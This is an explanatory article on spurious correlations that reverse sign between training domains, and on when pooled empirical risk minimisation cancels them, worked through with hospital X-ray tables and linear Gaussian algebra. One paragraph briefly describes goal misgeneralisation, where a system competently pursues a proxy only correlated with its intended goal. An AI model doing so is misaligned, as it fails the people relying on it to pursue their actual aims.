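# Spurious correlations that reverse between training domains, and when pooled training ignores them

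## Domains, pooled training and a correlation that changes sign

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in one dataset but changes or vanishes in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the stock example as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network trained on them learns to label green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

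Much of the research on this problem looks for training methods that make a model ignore the background and rely on the animal. Many of those methods require labels showing which source each example came from. But ordinary training can sometimes have the same effect by accident. Suppose a feature predicts the answer well in every source of data, but in opposite directions in different sources. If one model is trained on all the data together, without source labels, the two directions may cancel, and the feature then gets no weight.

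### The vocabulary

A *domain* is a source of data with its own probability distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Arjovsky and colleagues call this an "environment", and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably.

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. For a temperature forecast, the loss is usually the squared error, so a forecast three degrees off has a loss of 9. A predictor's *risk* is its average loss over a whole distribution. Nobody can observe the whole distribution, so *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the n available examples.

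*Pooled ERM* is ERM on the union of all the domains, with the domain labels ignored. Two hospitals' X-rays go into one folder, and the winner is whichever model makes the fewest errors on the folder. Write π_e for the share of the data that comes from domain e, and R_e(f) for the risk of a predictor f in that domain. With enough data, pooled ERM minimises

R(f) = Σ_e π_e R_e(f),

a weighted average of the risks in the separate domains. Arjovsky and colleagues object to this kind of mixing, since it throws away the information that would reveal which correlations are stable. Often there is no alternative. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) takes pooled data without domain labels as its starting point, because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata.

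An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every domain. For example, a shadow on the lung in a chest X-ray might agree with a pneumonia diagnosis in 75 out of 100 cases at every hospital. A *spurious feature* has a relation to the label that changes between domains. An example is a mark in the corner of the X-ray that depends on how each hospital runs its scanners. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) define the two using distributions conditioned on the invariant part of the input. The label has the same conditional distribution in every domain, while the spurious part has a different one in at least two domains.

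That definition covers correlations that keep their sign across domains as well as those that reverse. A mark that agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time in one hospital and 90% in another is spurious, and so is a mark that agrees 80% of the time in one and 20% in another, but pooled ERM treats the two marks very differently.

"Spurious" also has an older meaning in statistics, where a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, is not one a person would use, or does social harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not another. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the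 night, so a bright night predicts the tide without causing it. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, but by the test of change across domains it isn't, as long as it holds in every domain.

### Two hospitals and a scanner mark

Take two hospitals with 100 patients each, 50 sick and 50 healthy. The counts are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Sick, mark | Sick, no mark | Healthy, mark | Healthy, no mark | Mark agrees with diagnosis |
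|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80 of 100 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 20 of 100 |
| Pooled | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |

The rule "a mark means sick" is right 80% of the time in Hospital A and 20% of the time in Hospital B. The opposite rule, "a mark means healthy", is right 80% of the time in B, so the mark is as informative there as in A. In the pooled data, half of the marked patients and half of the unmarked patients are sick, so both rules are right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

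This is Simpson's paradox in the broad sense used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), where an association present in the subgroups disappears in the whole population. The strict form, called association reversal, requires that no two subgroups have associations in opposite directions and that the pooled association differ in direction from theirs. This case does not fit the strict form because the associations in A and B have opposite signs.

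We can now add the lung shadow, which agrees with the diagnosis in 75 of 100 cases in both hospitals. We assume that the shadow and the mark are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. This example illustrates three more terms.

The *per-domain optimum* is the predictor with the lowest expected loss in a single domain. In Hospital A, it follows the mark even when the shadow conflicts with it, because the mark is right 80% of the time and the shadow 75%. In Hospital B, it follows the reverse of the mark, also with 80% accuracy. The *invariant predictor* is the best predictor that uses only invariant features. Here it diagnoses by the shadow and is right 75% of the time in either hospital. The *pooled optimum* is the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the mixture of all the training domains. The mark carries no information in the mixture, whether or not the shadow is also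 known, so the pooled optimum also diagnoses by the shadow.

So given enough data, pooled ERM learns the invariant predictor without domain labels or a method for finding invariance. Its accuracy in each training hospital is five percentage points lower than that of a model built for that hospital alone, but it stays at 75% in a third hospital where the mark has a different correlation with the label, or none. The best model for hospital A would drop to 50% in the third hospital if the mark were pure noise there.

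The example is deliberately simple, in that both hospitals have the same proportion of sick patients and nothing in the image shows which hospital it came from. Real X-rays tend to break both conditions, and pooling can then create a correlation that exists in neither hospital, rather than cancel existing ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of sick above healthy. Their networks picked up, among other things, a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from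 those two and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. When the team resampled the data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.739 for the original two hospitals and 0.732 for the third.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They split the test patients into four groups by hospital and diagnosis, and tracked accuracy in the group that did worst. Across four X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels, adding a second hospital's data to the training set lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings, even though the tests included patients from the added hospital. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as one would expect if the models were inferring the hospital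 from the image and using it to predict the diagnosis.

A model that can identify the hospital from the image can still use the mark, even though the mark's correlations with the label cancel in the table. It could follow the mark in A, predict the opposite in B, and score 80% on the pooled data. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Anything in the input that reveals the domain is a *domain cue*, and the 75% answer holds only if the model has no domain cue it can use.

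### Reversal during training and reversal afterwards

The literature usually discusses a similar case in which pooled training does not ignore the spurious correlation. The correlation has the same sign in all the training domains, though its strength may vary, and reverses only in a new test domain.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' cow example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% do in another. A method that compares the countries can use this difference, but it doesn't help pooled ERM, because green pasture predicts cows in both countries.

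Suppose we replace Hospital B with Hospital D, where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases. When A and D are pooled in equal parts, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases. The shadow agrees in only 75%, so the pooled optimum now diagnoses by the mark. At a hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 10% of cases, that predictor will be right in only 10% of cases. Arjovsky and colleagues built a set of coloured digits with the same proportions, in which colour corresponds to the mark and shape to the shadow. Their ERM model classified 17.1% of the test images correctly.

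In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) gives a spurious feature a coefficient of +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. A regression trained in the first environment relied on the feature, and its error in the second was about 18 times its training error. More data did not shrink the ratio. Fokoué presents this as evidence that ERM cannot be trusted under a change of environment, which is fair for a model trained on only one of the two signs. But if the same regression is trained on equal amounts of data from both environments, the feature's covariance with the label is +1 in half the data and −1 in the other half, which averages to zero. The feature is also uncorrelated with the other input, so its weight in the pooled regression is exactly zero.

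The two cases are easy to confuse because the same phrases cover both. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, says the standard assumption is that spurious correlations vary across the training environments, and its training sets vary the strength of the correlation. "Vary" could mean that the correlation holds for 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in another, or for 80% and 20%. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a spurious feature by a difference between the training and test distributions, so its definition doesn't cover differences between domains within the training set. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that ERM did worse than chance when a spurious correlation flipped in the test environment.

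The strongest statement against pooling comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who write that ERM "would never discover the desired invariance" in their opening example. This is true of the example because the spurious feature is the label plus some noise in both training environments, so its correlation with the label is always positive and pooling cannot cancel it. The example does not show that pooled training fails in general.

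In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, a few domains that differ a lot can be more informative than many similar ones, because comparing them exposes the spurious feature. Pooled ERM doesn't compare domains. It responds to the average correlation across them, which can still be strong when two domains differ enormously.

### Removing a feature and learning what is invariant

Two questions remain. When does averaging over domains remove a spurious feature, exactly or nearly, in models more complicated than a table of counts? And has a model that no longer relies on the feature because of this averaging learned what is invariant?

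There is good reason to doubt that it has, because the pooled optimum depends on how many X-rays each hospital sends, and which features are invariant does not. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, call a representation domain-invariant if the label relates to it in the same way across the observed domains, and domain-general if that holds across every domain the same causal process could produce. The shadow rule is domain-general if the shadow behaves the same way in all of those domains. Pooled ERM tests for neither property, and it found the rule because the shadow had the lowest average loss in that particular mixture. Someone who only wants a model that works at the next hospital may not care, since the rule gives the same diagnoses whether it came from a careful search for invariance or a lucky balance of data. But the balance may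 be different in the next training run, and pooled ERM might then learn a different rule.

This matters for AI safety because developers often train on varied data in the hope that the variety will stop the model from relying on cues they never intended it to use. In systems that act, the corresponding failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy that was only correlated with the intended goal during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies one source of the problem as training in which situations that separate the proxy from the true goal occur so rarely that a policy pursuing the proxy is still close to optimal on average.

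The hospital table shows the same effect. If Hospital B supplies only 5% of the X-rays and Hospital A the other 95%, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 cases of 100, two more than the shadow does. The pooled optimum is again to diagnose by the mark, which gives the wrong answer for four out of five patients at Hospital B.

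## The linear Gaussian model worked through

The hospital table shows the cancellation for a single set of counts. With continuous quantities in place of the yes-or-no marks, short algebra shows it for a correlation of any strength. The algebra also shows what happens to the weight on the invariant feature while the spurious one cancels, which the table does not show.

### The model

All the quantities have mean zero. The invariant feature X1 has variance v, and the label depends on it in the same way everywhere:

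Y = w·X1 + ε,

where ε is noise with variance σ². The spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the domain:

X2 = s_e·Y + η,

where η is more noise, with variance τ². X1, ε and η are independent of each other and follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions). In domain A the coefficient s_e is +s, and in domain B it is −s. Nothing else differs between the two.

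So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, study the same model with several features of each kind, and illustrate it with lung cancer. Smoking corresponds to X1, since it is a cause whose influence on cancer is the same at every hospital, and technicians' marks on the X-ray correspond to X2. The lung shadow in the earlier example is a symptom, so strictly it can't be X1, which is a cause of Y. This matters little, because Wald and colleagues show that their analysis can treat stable symptoms as if they were causes.

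The model goes back to Arjovsky and colleagues, who set w, s and τ² to 1 and gave X2 the same sign in every domain. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lets the coefficient differ between two domains, including in sign.

### The best predictor in one domain

A linear predictor is a·X1 + b·X2, and least squares chooses the a and b with the smallest mean squared error. At the minimum, the remaining error must be uncorrelated with each feature, since otherwise a small change in that feature's weight would reduce it further. This requirement gives one equation per feature, and the two together are the *normal equations*:

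mean(X1·Y) = a·mean(X1²) + b·mean(X1·X2)

mean(X2·Y) = a·mean(X1·X2) + b·mean(X2²)

The five averages follow directly from the definitions of Y and X2.

| Average of | In domain e | Over A and B in equal parts | A and B with w, s and all variances equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1² | v | v | 1 and 1 |
| X1·X2 | s_e·w·v | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| X2² | s²(w²v + σ²) + τ² | the same | 3 and 3 |
| X1·Y | w·v | w·v | 1 and 1 |
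| X2·Y | s_e(w²v + σ²) | 0 | 2 and −2 |

For a single domain, the first equation reads w·v = a·v + b·s_e·w·v, so a = w(1 − s_e·b). Substituting this into the second equation removes every term that contains v and leaves b(s²σ² + τ²) = s_e·σ². The per-domain optimum is therefore

weight on X1: w·τ² / (s²σ² + τ²)

weight on X2: s_e·σ² / (s²σ² + τ²)

These results follow from combining two estimates of the label. The first, w·X1, uses only X1 and has error variance σ². The second, X2/s_e, has error variance τ²/s². The best combination weights each estimate by its precision, so the spurious feature X2 gets almost all the weight when τ² is small and almost none when τ² is large. The combined error variance is σ²τ²/(s²σ² + τ²), which is always smaller than σ².

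The weight on X1 is the same in A and B. Only the weight on X2 changes sign.

With w, s and all the variances set to 1, the optimal coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) in domain A and (0.5, −0.5) in domain B. The predictor's error in A is 0.5ε − 0.5η, so its mean squared error is 0.5, and it is the same in B. X1 alone would have a mean squared error of 1 in either domain, and X2 alone, with the right sign, would have 2/3. The spurious feature is therefore the better single predictor in each domain, as the scanner mark was.

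The predictors don't transfer between domains. If we use A's optimal predictor in domain B, where X2 is −Y + η, the error becomes X1 + 1.5ε − 0.5η, with a mean square of 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Predicting zero for every example would give a mean squared error of only 2, the variance of Y. A's predictor does worse than that because its X2 term has the wrong sign in B.

Least squares uses only variances and covariances, so the formulas above hold for any distributions that share them. If the variables are also Gaussian, no nonlinear predictor can beat the linear one within a single domain.

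### Both domains together

Now suppose A and B each supply half of the data and the domain labels are gone. The normal equations keep their form, with each average taken over the whole mixture. The two averages that carry the sign of s_e are both zero, as the table's third column shows, and the equations come apart:

w·v = a·v

0 = b·(s²(w²v + σ²) + τ²)

The bracketed term in the second equation is the variance of X2, which is positive, so b must be zero. The first equation gives a = w. So for any value of s and any amount of noise, the pooled optimum is (w, 0), which is the invariant predictor. In the numerical example it is (1, 0), with an error of 1 in each domain.

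This result requires X2 to be uncorrelated with both Y and X1 in the mixture. If X2 were uncorrelated with Y but still correlated with X1, least squares could use it to cancel out part of X1. Here the reversal removes both correlations, because X2 is connected to X1 only through Y.

Arjovsky and colleagues' example has no reversal. Their two training domains differ only in the variance of X1 and of the label noise, which is 10 for both in one domain and 20 for both in the other. The per-domain formula gives X2 a weight of 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second. Pooling the domains in equal parts gives X2 a weight of 15/16, or about 0.94, and X1 the remaining 1/16. Reversing only the sign of X2 in the noisier domain lowers its pooled weight to about −0.17. The weight isn't exactly zero because the noisier domain has larger covariances and so counts for more. Exact cancellation also requires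 equal amounts of data from the two domains.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, similarly prove that under certain data conditions ERM can perform about as well as a model built for invariance. They also find that learned models get closer to that standard as the training data contain more distribution shift. In the model here, a large shift is not enough for pooled training to ignore X2 if the coefficient has the same sign in both domains. Coefficients of 1 and 3 differ by as much as +1 and −1 do, but they give X2 a pooled weight of 2/7 when all other parameters are 1.

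### The cancellation on the loss

The same result is visible in the errors themselves, without solving any equations. Keep w, s and the variances at 1, fix the weight on X1 at 1, and let the weight b on X2 vary. The mean squared errors are

domain A: 1 − 2b + 3b²

domain B: 1 + 2b + 3b²

average: 1 + 3b²

The term in b comes from the covariance between X2 and ε, the part of the label that X1 cannot predict. That covariance is +1 in A and −1 in B. The term in b² comes from the variance of X2, which is 3 in both.

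Training on domain A alone would give b = 1/3, which lowers A's error from 1 to 2/3 but raises domain B's from 1 to 2. Training on B alone would give b = −1/3, which lowers B's error to 2/3 and raises A's to 2. For a very small positive b, the decrease in A's error nearly equals the increase in B's. When the two errors are averaged, only an increase of 3b² remains, because X2 adds its own variance to the prediction in both domains. The average error is therefore lowest at b = 0, even though neither domain's own error is.

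Letting both weights vary doesn't change this. The pooled error is then

1 + (1 − a)² + 3b²,

which has its only minimum at a = 1 and b = 0. A's own optimum, (0.5, 0.5), scores 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2 on this formula, the average of its 0.5 in A and its 3.5 in B.

This analysis concerns linear predictors. A nonlinear predictor could do better on the mixture, because X1·X2 tends to be positive in A and negative in B, which provides some evidence of the domain.

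### Why the pooled optimum is not the average

The pooled optimum is (1, 0), which differs from the average of the two domains' solutions, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). That average is (0.5, 0). Its weight on X2 is correct because +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, but its weight on X1 is half the optimal value, and its error is 1.25 in both domains.

The missing half of X1 reaches the prediction through X2. In domain A, X2 contains a copy of X1 because it contains Y. A weight of 0.5 on X2 therefore adds 0.5·X1 to the prediction, and the direct weight on X1 supplies the other 0.5. In domain B, X2 contains a copy of −X1 and its weight is −0.5, so it also adds 0.5·X1. Averaging the weights across the two domains removes this contribution by setting the weight on X2 to zero, but leaves the direct weight on X1 at 0.5.

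To get the pooled optimum from the separate solutions, we have to weight each one by its domain's covariance matrix. Write β_e for the pair of optimal weights in domain e, and C_e for the matrix that holds the averages of X1², X1·X2 and X2² there. The normal equations for one domain say that C_e·β_e equals the pair of covariances between the features and the label. Pooling averages these covariances and averages the matrices, so

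β_pooled = (Σ_e π_e C_e)⁻¹ · Σ_e π_e C_e β_e.

With the example's numbers, C_A has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), and C_B has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 3). The products are

C_A β_A = (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5, 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5) = (1, 2)

C_B β_B = (1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5), (−1) × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.5)) = (1, −2)

The average of the products is (1, 0). The average of the matrices has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), and multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives (1, 0). Pooling recovers the full weight on X1 because the first entry of each product includes the covariance of X1 and X2 times the weight on X2. Both factors change sign between the domains, so this term keeps its sign and does not cancel in the average.

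Fan and colleagues instead write the per-domain optimum as the invariant weights plus a bias, which is C_e⁻¹ times the covariances between the features and the noise ε. Those covariances are (0, 1) in A and (0, −1) in B, so they cancel. Multiplying them by the inverse matrices gives biases of (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), whose first entries do not cancel. Fan and colleagues say that pooled least squares is a fair estimate only when the domains' biases "happen to cancel", but their condition for this applies to the covariances with the noise. Anyone who checked the fitted weights instead would wrongly conclude that half of the bias survives pooling.

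The weighting formula is an old one in meta-analysis. *The Synthesis of Regression Slopes in Meta-Analysis* (Becker and Wu, 2007) covers how to combine regressions from several published studies without the raw data. It shows that if every study uses the same predictors, weighting each study's slopes by the matrix of its predictors' squares and products gives exactly the estimate from the pooled sample. The method assumes that all the studies estimate the same true slopes. A and B have different true slopes, but the identity is algebraic and still holds.

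Published studies rarely report those matrices in full. As one fallback, Becker and Wu suggest treating the slopes within a study as independent, and they expect this to do little harm if the studies' models are well specified. But in the two-domain example, the slopes have the same variances in A and B, so the fallback reduces to the plain average and gives X1 only half its proper weight.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) derived the same formula in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, where they wanted to merge language models that different groups had fine-tuned on private data. For linear models, they looked for a single set of weights whose predictions stay as close as possible to those of each original model on that model's own data. Fitting the original models' predictions gives the same answer as fitting the true labels, because a least-squares model's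 errors are uncorrelated with its inputs. They note that the formula becomes a plain average when all the matrices are equal. The matrices of A and B have the same diagonals but differ in the sign of one covariance, which is enough to make the plain average wrong.

For language models, Jin and colleagues apply the formula to each linear layer separately. The full formula broke the merged model for some architectures, so they multiply the off-diagonal entries by a factor, usually 0.9 but 0.1 for T5-base. In the two-domain example, a factor of 0.9 would give X1 a weight of 0.95, and a factor of 0.1 would give it 0.55. X2 would get zero weight in both cases. So training a model at each hospital and merging the models afterwards can remove the spurious feature but still produce a worse predictor than pooled training would.

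Plain averaging does worse as the spurious feature becomes more predictive within each domain. If τ² is 0.1 instead of 1, each domain's optimum relies mostly on X2 and gives X1 a weight of only 1/11. The plain average is then (1/11, 0), with an error of about 1.83, not much better than always predicting zero. The pooled optimum is still (1, 0), with an error of 1.

### What ignoring the feature costs

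The pooled optimum has an error of 1 in each training domain, where 0.5 was possible. Half of its error is avoidable for anyone who knows which domain an example comes from, because they can use A's weights in A and B's weights in B. In general, the pooled error is σ² and the per-domain error is σ²τ²/(s²σ² + τ²), so pooling multiplies the error by

1 + s²σ²/τ².

This factor is 11 when τ² is 0.1, and it has no upper limit. The better a spurious feature predicts the label within each domain, the more pooled training loses by ignoring it, but the cancellation is still exact.

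In return, the error no longer depends on s_e. The predictor w·X1 does not use X2, so its error is ε in every domain, with a mean square of σ², even if the variance of X1 changes. A's optimum has a mean squared error of 1.5 − 1.5·s_e + 0.5·s_e² in a domain with coefficient s_e, if everything else stays at 1. The table compares these two errors with the lowest error that a predictor fitted to the new domain could achieve.

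| Coefficient s_e in the new domain | A's optimum | Pooled optimum | Best possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 (domain B) | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (domain A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The error of A's optimum grows with the square of s_e once the coefficient is far from its value in A. Wald and colleagues observe that a linear classifier with any weight on a spurious feature can likewise have arbitrarily high loss, because a new domain can "reverse and magnify" the correlations from training. Fan and colleagues consider all distributions that keep the expected label given the invariant features unchanged and that share a common limit on the noise and on the size of the features. They prove that the invariant weights have the lowest worst-case error of any linear predictor over this set. This guarantee applies to pooled training when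 it produces those weights.

The guarantee depends on w and σ² staying the same. If the relation between X1 and Y changes at the next hospital, the invariant predictor loses accuracy like any other predictor.

A worst-case guarantee may not be worth the extra error it brings in domains like A. A's optimum does better than the pooled one in every domain where s_e lies between about 0.38 and 2.62, so it tolerates a fair amount of change as long as the sign holds and the coefficient doesn't shrink too far. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe this as a trade-off between stability and average performance, and conclude that the right amount of stability depends on how worried one is about large shifts. If the next domain is certain to resemble either A or B, A's optimum has an error of 0.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second,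 so it beats the pooled optimum on average only when the probability of A is above five in six. When that probability is near five in six, a predictor with a smaller positive weight on X2 than A's optimum would beat them both.

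## When the pooled weight is exactly zero, and how large it is otherwise

The two domains in the worked example had equal amounts of data, equal noise and opposite coefficients. Real hospitals won't match this exactly. To see how much of the cancellation remains, we let the domains differ in their shares of the data π_e, their coefficients s_e and their noise variances, now written σ_e². The weight w that connects X1 to Y stays the same in every domain.

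### The condition and its proof

Pooled least squares returns the invariant predictor w·X1 if and only if the pooled average of X2·ε is zero. In this model the average is

c = Σ_e π_e s_e σ_e²,

because X2 contains s_e copies of ε, and everything else in X2 is independent of ε.

To prove the condition, take the two normal equations for the pooled data and replace Y by w·X1 + ε. After moving the terms in w to the other side, they read

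(a − w)·mean(X1²) + b·mean(X1·X2) = mean(X1·ε) = 0

(a − w)·mean(X1·X2) + b·mean(X2²) = mean(X2·ε) = c

If the solution is a = w and b = 0, the left side of the second equation is zero, so c must be zero. Conversely, if c is zero, then a = w and b = 0 solve both equations. This solution is unique because the noise η stops X2 from being an exact multiple of X1.

Solving the equations for a general c gives the size of the weight as well:

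b = c / D, where D = mean(X2²) − mean(X1·X2)² / mean(X1²).

D is the part of X2's variance that X1 does not explain. It is always positive, so the pooled weight on X2 has the same sign as c.

The variance of X1, the noise τ² in X2 and the weight w do not appear in c, so they affect the size of a non-zero pooled weight but not whether the pooled weight is zero. The shares and noise variances are all positive, so the terms of c can cancel only if s_e is positive in some domains and negative in others. In an example by Fan and colleagues, two domains differ only in the noise of the label. The coefficient of X2 is the same in both, so X2 still has a non-zero pooled covariance with the noise, however much the two noise levels differ.

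The formula also implies that using X2 lowers the pooled error from the average noise variance to that average minus c²/D. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, argues that a system that models the true process behind the data could have a higher training error than one that models spurious correlations. Here that happens whenever c is not zero. When c is zero, no linear predictor has a lower expected error on the mixture than the invariant one.

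### The bias in general

Fan and colleagues state the condition for any number of features. They call a feature a *pooled linear spurious variable* if the weighted average of its covariance with the noise across domains is not zero. X2 in the mirror-image example does not meet this definition, even though it correlates with the noise in both domains and is therefore spurious in each.

They then bound how far the pooled optimum lies from the invariant weights. Collect the averaged covariances between the features and the noise in a vector, and let its length be ‖c‖. If the eigenvalues of every domain's covariance matrix lie between κ_L and κ_U, then

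‖c‖ / κ_U ≤ distance from the invariant weights ≤ ‖c‖ / κ_L.

As in the proof above, this holds because the difference between the two sets of weights is the inverse of the pooled covariance matrix times the vector of covariances. The lower bound is the more important one, because it means that pooled least squares cannot come close to the invariant weights while the averaged covariance is large. More data doesn't help, since the bound applies to the optimum that the estimates converge to. Fan and colleagues expect the bias to persist if one adds a penalty on the weights.

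*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, a 2024 follow-up, extends the result to nonlinear regression. It calls the corresponding quantity the "bias mean" and proves that ordinary least squares misses the target function when the bias mean is positive.

### Unequal shares

Suppose everything is as in the mirror-image example, with w, all variances and the size of s equal to 1, but Hospital A supplies more of the data than Hospital B. Write m for the average sign, which is A's share minus B's share. Then c = m, the pooled average of X1·X2 is also m, and the mean of X2² is 3, so

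weight on X2 = m / (3 − m²).

| Share of A | Average sign m | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

With a 60 to 40 split, pooled training gives the spurious feature a weight of about 0.07, compared with 0.5 from training on A alone. Each domain's covariance matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.59 and 3.41, so by Fan and colleagues' bounds, the distance between the pooled and invariant weights is between 0.06 and 0.34. The actual distance is 0.07, close to the lower bound.

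At 60 to 40, the pooled weight on X2 is smaller than 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the average sign times the weight that A alone would give. This is because X2 contains X1 with a plus sign in A and a minus sign in B. Within one domain, the regression can correct for that copy of X1 by lowering the direct weight on X1. In the mixture, no single correction fits both domains, so most of the copy acts as extra noise in X2.

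A small remaining weight can still raise the predictor's error in a new domain with a large coefficient, but by much less than A's own optimum would. In a domain with a coefficient of −5, the error is 1 for the invariant predictor, 1.92 for the 60/40 predictor, and 21.5 for A's own optimum.

### Unequal noise

Balancing the number of patients isn't enough to make the pooled weight zero if the labels are noisier in one hospital. Suppose the shares are equal, the coefficients are +1 in A and −1 in B, and the label noise has variance 1 in A and 4 in B. Then c = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5. The average of X1·X2 is zero, and the mean of X2² is 3 in A and 6 in B, so D = 4.5. The pooled weight on X2 is −1.5/4.5 = −1/3, which has the wrong sign for A.

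This happens because the loss is squared error. X2 helps by predicting the noise ε, and the squared noise is four times as large in B as in A. A small negative weight on X2 therefore removes more error in B than it adds in A. At the pooled optimum both hospitals have an error of 2, whereas the invariant predictor has an error of 1 in A and 4 in B.

The cancellation would return only if each domain's share of the data were inversely proportional to its noise. In the reversed version of Arjovsky and colleagues' example, two thirds of the data would have to come from the quieter domain and one third from the noisier one. Choosing those shares requires knowing which domain each data point came from.

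### Means that differ between domains

So far every quantity has had a mean of zero in every domain. Now suppose Hospital A has more disease than X1 accounts for and Hospital B has less. The residual Y − w·X1 then has a positive mean in A and a negative mean in B. Strictly, the relation between X1 and Y is no longer invariant, because the intercept differs between the hospitals even though the slope is the same.

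A regression with an intercept subtracts the overall mean, but it cannot subtract each hospital's own mean without knowing the hospitals. Write μ_e for the mean of X2 in domain e, δ_e for the mean of the residual, and μ and δ for the overall means. If X1 has the same mean everywhere, the covariance that must vanish is

Σ_e π_e s_e σ_e² + Σ_e π_e (μ_e − μ)(δ_e − δ).

The first sum is the earlier condition. The second is a between-domain term, which is positive when X2 and the residual are high in the same hospitals.

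With equal shares, unit variances and coefficients of +1 and −1, the first sum is zero. Suppose the residual averages 1 in A and −1 in B, and X2 does too, for instance because the scanners have different brightness settings. The second sum is then 1. The variance of X2 is 3 within each hospital and 4 overall, so X2 gets a weight of 1/4. This is more than the weight from the 75/25 split, even though the correlations within the hospitals cancel exactly.

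The brightness setting matters in this example. If X2 were just s_e·Y plus mean-zero noise, raising A's labels by 1 would raise X2 by 1 in A, and lowering B's labels by 1 would also raise X2 by 1 in B, because B's coefficient is negative. X2 would then have the same mean in both hospitals, and the between-domain term would be zero. The term is nonzero only if a separate difference between the hospitals, such as brightness, shifts X2, which then works as a domain cue. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks had such a cue in the metal token.

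### Correlation with the label is the wrong test

It would be convenient to check for cancellation by measuring the pooled correlation between X2 and Y. For mirror-image domains this gives the right answer, but in general it doesn't, because

covariance of X2 with Y = w · (covariance of X2 with X1) + c.

Only c determines whether X2 gets a nonzero weight, because the other term is information that X1 already supplies. The table keeps the noise variances at 1 in A and 4 in B and changes only the shares.

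| Share of A | Pooled covariance of X2 and Y | c | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.33 |
| 5/7 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

With a share of 0.8, the less noisy domain contributes 0.8 × 1 to c and the noisier one contributes −0.2 × 4, and these cancel exactly. X2 and Y still have a pooled covariance of 0.6, so a regression on X2 alone would give X2 a weight of 1/6. When the regression also includes X1, the weight on X2 is zero.

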